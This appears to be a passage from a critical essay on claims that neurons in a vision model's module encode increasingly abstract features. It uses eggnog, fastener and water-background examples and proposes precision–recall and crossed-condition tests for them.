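The objects in Tang and colleagues' fastener set have only their use in common, and relations can connect things that look just as different. For example, "supporting" applies both to a table under a vase and to a bridge under a train. No standard measure captures this kind of abstraction directly, but psychologists have long asked people how concrete a word's meaning is.

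*Concreteness ratings for 40 thousand generally known English word lemmas* (Brysbaert, Warriner and Kuperman, 2014) presented the largest set of concreteness ratings for English at the time. More than 4,000 people rated words from 1 (abstract) to 5 (concrete), and most words received at least 25 valid ratings. Raters were told that a concrete word refers to something a person can experience directly through the senses or through actions. People can explain "couch" by pointing to one and "jump" by jumping, but they need other words to explain "justice".

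*Concreteness ratings*, a copy of the data on the sharing site Hugging Face, lists "saltwater" at 4.77 and "liquid" at 4.72, so people would almost certainly rate water as highly concrete too. Eggnog should also score near the top, because people can see and taste it. "Vertebrate" is a far broader category than "canine", but its rating is only a third of a point lower, at 4.38 compared with 4.71, so in this case concreteness falls much more slowly than generality rises.

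Fasteners are harder to rate for concreteness. Each object in the set is easy to point to, and a person could explain "fasten" by closing a padlock, which would count as concrete under the rating instructions. The rating might therefore be fairly high, although the objects differ in shape and material. Concreteness measures whether people can experience a thing directly, and a function can be easy to demonstrate without having a distinctive appearance.

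Brysbaert and colleagues also asked raters to consider all the senses, but the ratings mostly tracked sight and touch. "Deafening" scored only 1.41 and "noisy" 1.69, though people experience both directly by ear. This bias towards sight is less of a problem for images than for language in general. A deeper doubt is whether concrete and abstract are ends of one scale. The ratings have two peaks, one for concrete words and one for abstract words, and some psychologists take this as evidence of two kinds of meaning.

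### Three features on four scales

Tang and colleagues do not report any of these measures for their neurons, so the placements in the table are estimates. These estimates are based on the assumption that each neuron responds to what its top-activating images suggest, and they use complexity measured from pixels.

| Feature | Complexity | Generality in WordNet | Invariance to the main subject | Distance from appearance |
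|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggnog | Medium or high | Lowest: one class, height 0 | Low: the drink is the subject | Small |
| Fasteners | High: many different shapes | High: "artefact", coverage about 0.01 | Partial: the object changes but the use stays | Large |
| Water in the background | Low, if it resembles the sea features in ResNet50 | Very high on paper: "whole", coverage below 0.004 | High | Small: "saltwater" scores 4.77 |

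The order of the three features depends on the column. From least to most abstract, the order is water, eggnog and fasteners by complexity, but eggnog, fasteners and water by invariance to the main subject. Tang and colleagues report the second order. Eggnog and water are about equally distant from appearance, and fasteners are the most distant. "Abstraction increases with depth" is therefore several claims, and a layer-by-layer result can support one while contradicting another.

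Generality seems to agree with the reported order too, but only because the measure is misleading for backgrounds. Suppose the water neuron responds to container ships, drakes and orcas. WordNet classifies these by what they are, an artefact and two kinds of animal, so the narrowest category that contains all three is "whole", defined as an assemblage of parts that counts as a single entity. The average distance to "whole" is about 11 links, compared with 2.5 for the whale feature, but this greater distance has nothing to do with water.

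The neuron then has very low coverage, because "whole" includes all of ImageNet's animals and artefacts, well over 800 classes, and the neuron responds to only three of them. A neuron that responded to three unrelated classes for no reason would get a similar score. If the whale feature also responded to container ships, its coverage would drop from 1 to below 0.004. Olson and colleagues acknowledge that a single stray class can penalise an otherwise coherent feature too heavily. When a neuron responds to a background, every class can look like a stray, because the label names the object rather than the background.

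The problem is milder for the fasteners, because WordNet has a category for their function. Its "fastener" category includes padlocks and knots, but a necklace is a kind of jewellery, so the narrowest category for the whole set is "artefact", which covers about half of ImageNet's classes.

### The case for a single scale

A much older meaning of abstraction might unite these cases. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), the philosopher John Locke described a person who notices the same colour in chalk, snow and milk, sets aside everything else about them and forms the idea of whiteness. On this view, a feature is more abstract the more differences it leaves out. An eggnog neuron leaves out the differences between glasses of eggnog. A fastener neuron also leaves out shape and material, and a water neuron leaves out the subject of the photograph.

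A feature's abstractness could be measured by taking a neuron's top 20 images and calculating the fraction of the 190 possible pairs whose main subjects belong to different classes. If all 20 images show eggnog, the score is 0. If they show five kinds of fastener, with four images of each, 160 pairs differ and the score is 0.84. If they show 20 different subjects in front of water, the score is 1. These scores would give exactly the order that Tang and colleagues report, and they would not depend on WordNet's categories.

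The measure would need a second condition, because a polysemantic neuron that responds to twenty unrelated things also scores 1. The alignment score could partly provide one by checking that a single description fits all the images. Neurons for the colour blue or for horizontal edges are a harder problem. They would also score close to 1, because they respond across all sorts of subjects, but their top images do share a property. On Locke's account they would count as abstract, since he used whiteness as an example of an abstract idea.

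On this scale, edges and colours are highly abstract, even though ordinary vision models detect them first. The familiar progression from edges to objects would then run from more abstract to less. Yet Tang and colleagues cite Hubel and Wiesel's work on edge-detecting cells as part of a hierarchy of "increasingly abstract concepts", and that hierarchy is based on complexity. They can make the clear, testable claim that their module's neurons depend less on the main subject from layer to layer. But even if that is true, it would not be the progression that Hubel and Wiesel found in the visual cortex.

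## Features for specific objects

Tang and colleagues give the eggnog neuron as their example of a first layer that responds to specific objects. A specific feature responds to nearly all images of one kind of object and to little else. A neuron is not specific to eggnog if it is active for only one eggnog photograph in ten, or if it is also active for custard and wedding dresses.

### Precision and recall

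To test the two conditions, a researcher chooses a threshold and counts the neuron as active for every image that exceeds it. Recall measures the first condition and precision the second:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{\text{eggnog images above the threshold}}{\text{all eggnog images}}, \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{\text{eggnog images above the threshold}}{\text{all images above the threshold}}.$$

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (2023) used a similar pair of numbers to check a neuron's label. The first was the percentage of images of the labelled thing that activated the neuron to at least 80 per cent of its maximum, and the second was the percentage of all other images that did so.

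A neuron's low error rate on images without its labelled object can be misleading, because any one kind of object is rare in a large test set. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) reports that, among images from Google that did not show a buffet, 32.7 per cent activated the neuron labelled "buffet" at all, but only 0.8 per cent exceeded a threshold of 60 per cent. ImageNet's validation set has 50 images of eggnog and 49,950 of other things. If an eggnog neuron had the same 0.8 per cent error rate there, about 400 wrong images would pass the threshold along with at most 50 right ones, so its precision would be at most about 11 per cent.

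How much recall and precision an object detector needs is partly a matter of terminology. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, suggest a modest standard for calling a neuron an object detector. At some activation threshold, the neuron should respond to more than half of the images of its object, and more than half of the images it responds to should show that object. Requiring it to respond to nearly all images of its object and little else is a stricter standard.

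The researcher also has to name the kind of object before testing the neuron on new images. Otherwise, she could define the kind as "whatever activates this neuron", and every neuron would pass.

### What an eggnog neuron might respond to instead

A photograph of eggnog usually shows a pale, creamy surface and a glass, and often a festive table. A neuron that responds to any of these could have eggnog in all 20 of the images that activate it most. Testing the neuron on photographs that have one of these properties but lack the others, or that lack eggnog, can separate the possibilities.

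| The neuron might respond to | Active without eggnog | Inactive despite eggnog |
|---|---|---|
| A texture or material: a pale, creamy surface | A bowl of custard | Eggnog in an opaque mug, covered with cocoa |
| The container: a glass | A glass of red wine | Eggnog in a saucepan |
| A part: the nutmeg on top | Rice pudding with nutmeg | Eggnog without nutmeg |
| A typical setting: a festive table | Candles and holly around a roast | Eggnog on a bare kitchen counter |
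| A broader category: drinks | A cup of espresso | None |

The last row differs from the others because all eggnog is a drink. Photographs of eggnog can't show whether a neuron responds to eggnog specifically or to drinks in general, so the researcher has to test the neuron on images of other drinks.

A neuron could also respond to a combination, such as a pale liquid in a glass. Testing for this requires an image like a glass of milk, since custard and red wine each match only part of the combination. Eggnog without nutmeg looks much like a vanilla milkshake, so a neuron that responds differently to the two probably depends on the cinnamon stick or the holly. A neuron can therefore depend partly on the setting and still be an eggnog feature, as long as the setting alone doesn't activate it.

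Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, tested features with images that nearly fit a proposed label. One feature of an SAE trained on CLIP responded to Rio de Janeiro, the Brazilian flag and the pavement pattern of Copacabana Beach. It did not respond to Machu Picchu or the Argentinian flag, which counts against the broader label "South America". They then searched for a similar feature in DINOv2 and found one that also responded to the Brazilian pictures. However, its top images in ImageNet were of lamps, which shows that top images can refute a label (here, "Brazil") even when they can't confirm one.

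People also find it hard to tell from pictures alone how general a neuron's feature is. Gale and colleagues generated images that strongly activated individual neurons of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, and asked volunteers what object the images had in common. For the output neuron for eggnog, they answered "beverage" and "drink". The instructions encouraged broad answers by asking for simple names, such as "fish" instead of "goldfish". But the case shows how easily a reader could name a neuron too broadly, and naming one too narrowly is just as easy.

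### Three neurons with the same top 20

Suppose that three neurons all respond most strongly to the same 20 photographs of eggnog in glass mugs. The first is an eggnog neuron, the second responds to all drinks and the third responds only to eggnog in glass mugs. For the sake of the example, let the validation set contain 150 photographs of other drinks, 50 each for espresso, red wine and beer. With a threshold of 5, the counts might be these:

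| Neuron | Eggnog (50 images) | Other drinks (150) | Everything else (49,800) | Precision for eggnog | Recall for eggnog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eggnog | 48 | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| All drinks | 48 | 140 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.96 |
| Eggnog in glass mugs | 22 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.44 |

A researcher who looks only at the top 20 would label all three neurons "eggnog", and an AI judge that compares this label with the captions would agree. The full counts distinguish the neurons and show that the second is a good detector of drinks in general, with a precision of 188/190 (0.99) and a recall of 188/200 (0.94).

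A single threshold can hide the difference again. Suppose the drinks neuron's activation is between 8 and 10 for the 48 eggnog images and between 5 and 7.5 for everything else in its row. With a threshold of 8, the neuron has a precision of 1 and looks like an excellent eggnog neuron. Researchers therefore need to measure precision and recall over the whole range of activations. The network also uses the lower activations. In Tang and colleagues' module, the second layer computes weighted sums of the first layer's activations, so an activation of 6 for a cup of espresso affects the result.

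*Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations* (2024) found that images from the middle of the activation range revealed a bias that the researchers knew a model had learned, while the most activating images did not.

Looking at more photographs helps only if their number exceeds the size of the class. The top 50 of the drinks neuron would contain 48 pictures of eggnog and two others, which a reader might dismiss as noise, while the top 100 would be about half other drinks. In ImageNet's training set, which has about 1,300 images per class, even the top 1,000 could all be eggnog. Tang and colleagues ranked images from what they call the evaluation set, but do not say which part of ImageNet it came from. The 20 pictures of eggnog show that the neuron responds strongly to 40 per cent of the class if they used the validation set, but to only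 about 1.5 per cent if they used the training set.

Gale and colleagues recorded AlexNet's activations on the 721,536 ImageNet photographs it classified correctly. For one neuron, 59 of the 60 images with the highest activations showed monarch butterflies. These were less than 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarchs in the set, and 72 monarchs did not activate the neuron at all. At the activation threshold that best separated monarchs from other images, most of the monarchs were above the threshold, but about 99 per cent of the images above it showed something else. Gale and colleagues conclude that the neuron responds to some unknown property that is more common in monarchs than in other classes.

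Tang and colleagues' neurons may also respond to broad categories rather than specific objects. They argue that a group of neurons has to learn distinctions within its coarse category because it never trains on the others. But their formula for negative pairs adds an image from the category to one from a different category. Suppose that eggnog, espresso and red wine share a category, and that a neuron's activation is 2 for every drink and 0 for everything else. A positive pair, made of two drinks, gives 4 and contributes 4² = 16 to goodness. A negative pair gives 2 and contributes only 4. This neuron meets the objective well without distinguishing one drink from another. A neuron that responds only to eggnog meets it less well, because a pair of espresso and red wine gives 0. The objective therefore doesn't favour narrow neurons, although they can still arise because the loss depends on the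 average over the whole group.

Counting activations by class would take little work, because ImageNet images are already labeled. The counts would need some checking by eye, since each image has only one label. A photograph labeled "dining table" may also show eggnog, in which case an eggnog neuron's activation would be correct.

### Concept neurons in the brain

Neuroscientists have debated since the 1960s whether single cells can represent single things. Jerome Lettvin called such a cell a "grandmother cell", after a hypothetical cell that responds to pictures of one's grandmother. The best-known evidence, which includes the Halle Berry neuron, comes from Quian Quiroga's team, who recorded from epilepsy patients in the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory. *An extension of the localist representation theory* collects several more cases. The Halle Berry neuron also responded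 to the actress in a mask as Catwoman, and another neuron responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name.

These neurons are extremely selective, but some are not quite features for one person or thing. The Winfrey neuron also responded weakly to Whoopi Goldberg. According to *How Human Single-Neuron Recordings Can Help Us Understand Cognition*, a neuron for Jennifer Aniston did not respond when she was next to Brad Pitt, but it did respond to Lisa Kudrow, her co-star in *Friends*. *A theory of the brain* describes another neuron that responded to the Tower of Pisa and the Eiffel Tower but to no other landmark tested.

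Both conditions are difficult to check in a patient, who can look at far fewer pictures than a network can process. A neuron that responds to only one person in the test may also respond to people who weren't shown. Visual areas of the cortex also represent objects differently from the medial temporal lobe. Rey, Gori and colleagues (2020), in *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation*, note that responses in visual areas are typically graded, and that differences in strength help distinguish stimuli. The all-or-nothing picture of a concept neuron therefore fits memory areas better than the visual hierarchy that inspired Tang and colleagues.

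### Object detectors and multimodal neurons

In *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs*, Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2014) made an early claim that some neurons in artificial networks detect specific objects. They trained a convolutional network to sort photographs into 205 kinds of scene, such as bedrooms and art galleries, without any labels for objects. Online workers then looked at the 60 image regions that most activated each neuron, named the common theme and marked the regions that didn't fit. Zhou and colleagues accepted a theme if at least three quarters of the regions fitted it. In the last convolutional stage, 141 of the 256 neurons detected objects.

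Six of these neurons responded to lamps, but each preferred a different type. The features a network learns need not match predefined classes, so each neuron would have high precision but low recall for lamps in general, though it might do well on both measures for its preferred type.

Zhou and colleagues also tested the neurons on scenes in which people had outlined every object. Many neurons located their objects well, so the evidence goes beyond the top 60. But Gale and colleagues found that the neurons another method had rated as the best bus detectors in three later networks responded as strongly to many other images as to buses.

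Some neurons in CLIP more closely resemble the brain's concept neurons. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) describes a neuron in a convolutional version of CLIP that responds to photographs of Spider-Man, drawings of him and the written word "spider". It also responds to real spiders, so it is not a feature for one kind of object. Goh and colleagues call such neurons multimodal and compare them to topics, because each responds to a subject and things associated with it.

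Studying images from across a neuron's range of activations can reveal responses that are absent from its top images. Goh and colleagues collected about 650 images that activated a neuron for Donald Trump to different degrees and labelled them by hand. At activations more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90 per cent of the images related to Trump. The neuron also responded, less strongly, to people who had worked closely with him, such as Mike Pence and Steve Bannon. The top 20 images alone would have suggested that it responded only to Trump.

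OpenAI's researchers found that CLIP represents most of the people it recognises with combinations of neurons, rather than a separate neuron for each person. The same seems to be true of places. They reported that CLIP could often identify photographs taken in San Francisco, although they found no neuron for the city.

### Single-class features in sparse autoencoders

If objects correspond to directions that don't line up with neurons, SAEs should find more features for specific objects than a search through neurons does. The evidence is mixed. In layer 24 of DINOv2's 40 layers, Olson and colleagues found that most SAE features respond either to a single ImageNet class or to many dissimilar ones. They don't count the single-class features separately, but their total of 479 features with a coverage above 0.99 should include them, because a single-class feature always has a coverage of 1. At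 least 90 of the 479 respond to several classes, so at most 389 of the nearly half a million features could be specific. That is hard to reconcile with their description of layer 24, unless most features there are inactive or the total leaves out single-class features. Coverage also counts classes instead of images, so it doesn't show what share of the eggnog photographs activates a feature.

In *SALVE*, Flovik (2025) trained an SAE on the last layer of a small convolutional network that classifies images from Imagenette, a set of ten ImageNet classes, and found one dominant feature for each class. For a photograph of a golf ball, one feature responded to the ball, another to its dimpled surface and two more to parts of the golf club. When Flovik edited the network's weights to suppress the church feature, accuracy on churches fell almost to zero while accuracy on the other classes changed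 little, which shows that the network relied on that feature to recognise churches.

Ten classes are a very easy test of precision, though. Golf balls are the only balls in Imagenette, so a feature for balls in general would look exactly like a feature for golf balls. Another feature responded to tower shapes in both churches and old, column-shaped petrol pumps. When Flovik repeated the analysis on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, he found more features that several classes shared.

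In a larger model, the features for a class can be more spread out. *Line of Sight* (2025) took directions that steer a vision-language model from one ImageNet class towards another and rebuilt them from SAE features. About 20 features were enough to steer the model as well as the original direction did, and closely approximating the direction itself took up to 100. These features responded predictably to images of the two classes. A model can evidently represent a class such as eggnog well without having one feature that responds to all eggnog and nothing else.

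## Features for what objects are used for

Tang and colleagues describe a second-layer neuron for chains, padlocks and similar objects, which they say share "a fastening or linking function rather than an appearance". If so, the neuron responds to something that isn't directly visible in a photograph. This is a bolder claim than saying a neuron responds to eggnog, because photographs of eggnog look alike and a neuron can group them without any information about what eggnog is for.

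### What counts as a functional feature

A functional feature responds to things that people use for the same purpose, even when they differ in shape, material and usual setting. It responds little to things that look similar but have another use. For example, a functional feature for timekeeping would respond to a sundial, an hourglass and a digital watch, although the sundial may be a stone slab in a garden and the watch a piece of plastic on someone's wrist. It would respond little to a pressure gauge, even though the gauge has a round dial and a needle and looks more like a clock than the hourglass does.

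A neuron that seems to group objects by use may instead be responding to a shape or material they share, or to objects that often appear in the same photographs. For example, hammers and nails are often photographed together but have different uses, since a hammer drives things in and a nail holds things together.

An action in the picture is another possible cause. In *Uncovering Neural Geometry in Vision Models With Block-Sparse Featurizers*, Fel, Kowal and Byun describe a feature of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, that responds to the parts of a hand holding an object. The grip is visible in the image, so the model doesn't need to represent what the object is for. A functional feature for fastening should respond to a padlock lying on a bare table as well as to one that somebody is closing.

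Taxonomic classes are harder to separate from use, because people define many classes of man-made things by their use. WordNet groups sundials, hourglasses and watches under "timepiece", so a detector for that class would behave almost exactly like a functional feature. A class detector and a functional feature would respond differently to improvised objects, such as a stick pushed through a latch to keep a gate shut. The stick does the same job as a padlock, but WordNet doesn't list sticks as fasteners.

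CLIP may also group images together because people use the same word for them. "Button" can mean the disc on a shirt or the switch in a lift, so captions could bring pictures of the two closer together in CLIP's embedding, even though only the shirt button is used to fasten something.

Much of the research on use concerns affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions that an environment makes possible for someone. Affordances are broader than functions. A chair is for sitting on, but it also affords standing on, and a lake affords swimming although nobody made it for that purpose. A network could therefore have a feature for a functional category such as fasteners and still represent affordances poorly, or it could lack that feature and represent affordances well.

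### The fastener neuron

The objects in the example are all ImageNet classes: chains, padlocks, necklaces, hooks and knots. The first four are usually metal and knots are usually in rope, but "things with loops or curves" describes all five.

The description "things used for fastening" fits less well. It suits padlocks, knots and, much of the time, chains. Hooks more often hold things up than hold them together. People wear necklaces as decoration, and having a clasp doesn't make a necklace a fastener, since handbags have clasps too. Tang and colleagues include necklaces by adding "linking" to the description, but that word also describes the row of joined pieces that makes up a chain or necklace, which is part of its appearance. Judging by the list of objects alone, appearance explains the feature at least as well as their description does.

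WordNet's taxonomy explains part of the set, since it puts padlocks and knots under "fastener", a kind of restraint. "Chain" has several entries, including one for a restraint and one for a kind of necklace, so the word connects two of the objects in the set. If the neuron belongs to a group that Tang and colleagues trained on a coarse category of fasteners, their labels may also have caused some of the grouping.

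The way they selected neurons adds to the doubt. They kept those whose top 20 images had the most similar CLIP embeddings, so the fastener photographs probably had similar embeddings before the module processed them. This similarity might come from what the objects are used for, but it might also come from metal, loops, close-up views or words in captions, and a neuron that responded to any of these could pass the selection.

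The alignment score can't show whether the neuron responds to function or shape either. An AI judge that reads "a padlock on a gate" in a caption can mark "fastening" as present because it has learned from text what padlocks do. It would give the same mark if the neuron responded only to curved metal. Tang and colleagues could have asked the judges to score a rival sentence, such as "the image shows an object with loops or curves", against captions that also described shape. If both sentences fitted equally well, the scores would not support function over shape.

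### Separating use from look

A better test would vary use and look separately. It would need four sets of photographs, each showing a single object on a plain background, with no hands or other objects in the frame. One set would contain fasteners that look like the original examples, and another would contain fasteners that look different, such as plastic zips, buttons, rope and tape. The other two would contain objects that don't fasten, one with objects that look like the originals and one with objects that don't. Plain bangles would suit these last sets better than bracelets because they have no clasp.

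The table gives invented average activations for three possible neurons:

| Photographs | Neuron for use | Neuron for look | Neuron for the combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padlocks, metal chains, metal hooks | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Plastic zips, buttons, rope, tape | 8 | 1 | 2 |
| Bangles, stacks of rings, coiled wire | 1 | 8 | 2 |
| Sponges, cushions, loaves of bread | 1 | 1 | 1 |

All three neurons respond most strongly to the padlocks, chains and hooks, so their top 20 images could be identical. They differ in their responses to the other rows. To measure the effect of use, the researcher averages the two rows of fasteners and subtracts the average of the other two. For the neuron in the first column, this gives (9 + 8)/2 − (1 + 1)/2 = 7.5. The effect of look is the average of the two rows of curved metal objects minus the average of the other two, which is (9 + 1)/2 − (8 + 1)/2 = 0.5. For the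 neuron in the second column, the two values are swapped.

The neuron in the last column has an effect of 4 for both use and look. Its activation falls from 9 to 2 when a fastener doesn't look like the originals, so it responds to fasteners of one appearance. It would not meet the definition of a functional feature, though a researcher who tested only for an effect of use might call it one. It would still be more selective than a simple detector of curved metal.

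Zips and buttons are also fasteners in WordNet, so this test doesn't separate use from taxonomic class. Adding improvised fasteners, such as the stick in the latch, would help, although the picture must include the latch. Adding lift buttons would test for the influence of the word "button". A neuron that responds to both shirt buttons and lift buttons, but not to other switches, probably reflects their shared name.

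Tang and colleagues could get a first indication from images they already have. ImageNet has classes for safety pins, buckles, seat belts and sticking plasters, which all hold things in place but look different. It also has classes for coils and chain mail, which resemble chains but aren't fasteners. If the neuron responded far more strongly to chain mail than to seat belts, function would be an unlikely explanation. This would only be a rough guide, because the photographs also differ in background and in what else they show.

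### Matching objects for shape

The closest existing experiment to this control is in *Investigating action topography in visual cortex and deep artificial neural networks* (Cortinovis, Truong and colleagues, 2025), which used fMRI to measure the brain activity of 18 people as they viewed photographs of body parts and objects. The objects were tools, such as scissors; graspable things that aren't tools, such as bottles; and things too large to grasp, such as vehicles. The researchers matched the three kinds for overall shape and orientation, so that a difference between them wouldn't simply reflect, say, the long thin shape of many tools.

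In the left lateral occipitotemporal cortex, a visual region towards the side of the brain, tools produced the strongest response of the three kinds of object and ungraspable objects the weakest. The area that responded to tools overlapped with the area that responded to hands. Hands and tools look very different, but people use both to act on other things.

Cortinovis and colleagues then gave the photographs to artificial networks, including a topographic network, which arranges its units on a simulated sheet of cortex. They measured how often units for two categories occurred together, on a scale where 0.5 means no relationship. Hands and tools scored 0.59, and hands and other graspable objects scored 0.594, so the network showed no special connection between hands and tools. Even the 50 units that responded most selectively to tools responded about as strongly to the other objects.

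They also asked people to rate the images for action, and tested whether images with similar ratings produced similar activity in each layer of the networks. This time they included two ordinary convolutional networks, one trained to recognise objects and one trained to recognise actions in video clips. The action ratings were not significantly related to activity in any layer of any network. Activity was much more strongly related to whether an image showed a body part or an object, followed by shape. Training on actions was therefore not enough to produce the organisation found in the brain.

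This is good evidence against one kind of functional organisation, but it doesn't rule out a neuron for fasteners. Scissors and hammers are both tools with different uses, so a network could separate cutting from hammering without grouping tools with hands. The evidence also comes from only three networks, none of them trained on captions. Even the human brain didn't organise objects by action everywhere. In the ventral visual cortex, on the underside of the brain, tools produced the weakest response of the three kinds of object, so a network could lack the action organisation and still resemble that part of the brain.

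### Meaning and look in similarity judgements

Mahner, Muttenthaler and colleagues (2024), in *Dimensions underlying the representational alignment of deep neural networks with humans*, asked more broadly what makes two objects similar in a network's representations. They used 4.7 million human judgements in which someone saw three objects from a set of 1,854 and picked the odd one out. To get comparable choices from VGG-16, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, they took the activations of its second-to-last layer for 24,102 photographs of the same objects. For any three photographs, they multiplied the activations of each pair neuron by neuron and added up the products. The pair with the highest total counted as the most similar, and the third photograph was the odd one out.

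Such choices can show whether a network groups objects by use or by look. Suppose a network represents an object with two numbers, the first for fastening and the second for curved metal. A padlock is (1, 2), a plastic zip is (1, 0) and a metal bangle is (0, 2). Multiplying the matching numbers for each pair and adding the results gives 1 for the padlock and zip, 4 for the padlock and bangle, and 0 for the zip and bangle. The network therefore pairs the padlock with the bangle, and the zip is the odd one out. If fastening had twice the weight of curved metal instead, the numbers would be (2, 1), (2, 0) and (0, 1), and the bangle would be the odd one out.

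Mahner and colleagues worked in the opposite direction, inferring properties from choices. They found 68 dimensions that predicted people's choices and 70 that predicted VGG-16's. Two raters, who didn't know which dimensions came from people, judged whether each was mainly visual, mainly semantic (about meaning), mixed or unclear. Semantic dimensions dominated in people, while visual and mixed ones dominated in VGG-16. The visual bias was even stronger in the network's earlier layers, which fits the idea that information about meaning increases with depth.

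However, "semantic" covers much more than use. The network's semantic dimensions included whether something was related to food or technology and whether it was soft. A network could make such distinctions well without grouping things by what they are for, so the study tests function only indirectly.

Its finding about string is closely relevant to the fastener neuron. Both people and VGG-16 had a dimension that seemed to be about string. In people, it applied consistently to string-like things, but in VGG-16 it also applied strongly to things that weren't string-like. Mahner and colleagues suggest that VGG-16's dimension may reflect thin, curvy objects. Similarly, the network's animal dimension was high for some pictures of cages and mesh. The network may have learned this association because cages often appear in photographs of animals.

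Standard checks had seemed to support the labels given to the network's dimensions. In these checks, the researchers highlighted the image regions that mattered for a dimension, generated new images to maximise it, and altered the colour, shape or background of photographs. They saw the mismatches clearly only when they looked for images that scored high for the network and low for people. The same comparison would suit the fastener neuron. People could rate a large set of images for fastening, and the researcher could then examine the images with low ratings and high activations.

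### Affordances of places

The best evidence on affordances concerns ways of moving through a place. For *Humans and CNNs see differently*, an early report on one such project, Bartnik and Groen (2023) collected 231 photographs of indoor and outdoor scenes without prominent objects, people or animals. They recruited 152 people online to label properties of the scenes, including which actions each scene allowed, such as walking, swimming or climbing. About 22 people labelled each property of each photograph.

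The researchers used representational similarity analysis to compare people with networks. For every pair of scenes, they calculated how different people's labels were, then did the same for the activity in a layer of a network. A high correlation between the two lists of differences means that scenes with similar labels also produce similar activity. This part of the study used 90 photographs, so each list has 4,005 entries.

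Affordances were fairly distinct from the other properties, such as objects and materials. Their average correlation with those properties was 0.3, while the other properties correlated with one another at 0.61 on average. In brain scans of 12 people, affordances matched the activity of three scene-selective regions better than any other property. Networks trained to classify scenes matched affordances much less well than they matched the other properties, even though Bartnik and Groen reported only the best layer of each network.

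The full study, *Representation of locomotive action affordances in human behavior* (Bartnik and colleagues, 2025), extended the comparison to networks trained on objects, scenes and several other visual tasks. These networks again represented affordances less well than objects. Training networks directly on affordance labels improved the match with people, as did using language embeddings focused on affordances, but no model fully captured what people perceived.

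In the University of Amsterdam's plain-language account of the study, *What the human brain can do that AI can't* (2025), Iris Groen gives the example of a self-driving car that has to tell a bike path from a driveway. Both may be flat strips of asphalt, so they can look similar but have different uses, like the padlock and the bangle.

Bartnik and Groen note contrary evidence from 2017, when Michael Bonner and Russell Epstein linked the brain's representation of where people can walk indoors to features in the middle and upper layers of a scene-trained network. Bartnik and Groen suggest that the results may differ because the studies covered different actions and environments or measured affordances differently. Walking routes may also be easier to detect from appearance, since a doorway or a clear stretch of floor is visible. But in *Human and Deep Neural Network Alignment in Navigational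 Affordance Perception*, network features correlated only weakly with the paths people drew through scenes, even though people drew similar paths through the same scenes, so the images evidently contained usable cues.

### What captions could add

Most of these networks learned from images and category labels, or from images alone. A defender of the fastener neuron could reply that CLIP differs because it learned from captions, which often mention what people do with things, such as zipping up a bag, buttoning a coat or tying a boat to a post. If CLIP's text encoder gives captions about these actions similar embeddings, training will move the matching images closer together. CLIP could then represent function without using an object, and Tang and colleagues' module could inherit this information.

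The reply is plausible, and two of the results above support it. Language embeddings brought networks closer to people's judgements of affordances, though Bartnik and colleagues focused those embeddings on affordances, and ordinary captions don't have that focus. Mahner and colleagues found a smaller visual bias in CLIP than in VGG-16. But CLIP still had one, so its training on captions doesn't make function the default explanation for a set of metal objects with loops.

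To test whether captions supply the information, a researcher could train two copies of CLIP on the same images, one with the original captions and one with captions that leave out words for fastening, such as "tie", "lock" and "zip up". She could then train a GCFF module on each copy and show both the four sets of photographs. If neurons that respond to plastic zips and padlocks but not to bangles appeared only with the original captions, the captions would be the likely source. Comparing CLIP with DINOv2 would take much less computation, but the cause of any difference would be less clear because the two models also differ in their training images and methods.

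She could also apply cross-condition generalisation to CLIP's embedding directly, by training a linear decoder to tell padlocks, chains and hooks from bangles and coiled wire, then testing it on zips and buttons against sponges and cushions. If the decoder succeeded, a first-layer neuron in the module could respond to fastening too, because it also reads the embedding along one direction. Tang and colleagues would then need to explain why the functional features they report do not appear until the second layer.

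## Features for backgrounds and surroundings

Tang and colleagues report "environmental" features in their third layer, such as the neuron for water behind the subject, and describe them as independent of the foreground. A background feature can therefore be defined as one that is active whenever certain surroundings are in the picture, whatever stands in front of them, and inactive when the same subjects appear somewhere else. The water neuron's top images lend some support to the first condition because their subjects vary, but they don't test the second because none of them shows a subject away from water.

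### What else a water neuron might respond to

A neuron for ripple texture would be active for rippled water and for a close-up of creased silk, but might be inactive for a pond on a still day. A neuron for a scene category such as "harbour" would depend on the whole arrangement of the scene, including quays and cranes, so it might be active for a harbour that has dried out at low tide and inactive for a swimming pool.

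Background features are harder to distinguish from subject features when the subjects imply water. Photographs of container ships, ducks and orcas nearly always include water, so a neuron for aquatic subjects would have top images with varied foregrounds and water behind them, as a neuron for water backgrounds would. A ship in a dry dock would activate only the subject neuron, and a car in a flooded street would activate only the background neuron.

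Some features respond to properties of the whole image, such as its lighting, motion blur or artistic style. In their study of DINOv2, Fel and colleagues found hundreds of these SAE features that are active only on the model's register tokens, which are extra lists of numbers that the model computes alongside those for the patches. Although these features may not depend on the subject, they aren't background features either, because a property like motion blur can affect the subject as much as its surroundings.

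Water can also be the subject of a photograph, such as a breaking wave or a full glass. A neuron that responds to these and to the pond behind a duck detects water whether it is the subject or the background. Its response would still not depend on the object in front, but calling the neuron "environmental" would be misleading.

### Crossing subjects with backgrounds

These possibilities are hard to separate using ordinary photographs, because ducks are usually on water and cars are usually on roads. A researcher can separate them by cutting out the ducks and cars and pasting each one onto both backgrounds. The table gives invented average activations for four neurons, followed by three numbers calculated from them.

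| | Water | Ducks | Ducks on water only | Ducks or water |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Duck on water | 9 | 9 | 9 | 9 |
| Duck on a road | 1 | 8 | 1 | 9 |
| Car in water | 8 | 1 | 1 | 9 |
| Car on a road | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Effect of background | 8 | 1 | 4 | 4 |
| Effect of subject | 1 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | 8 | −8 |

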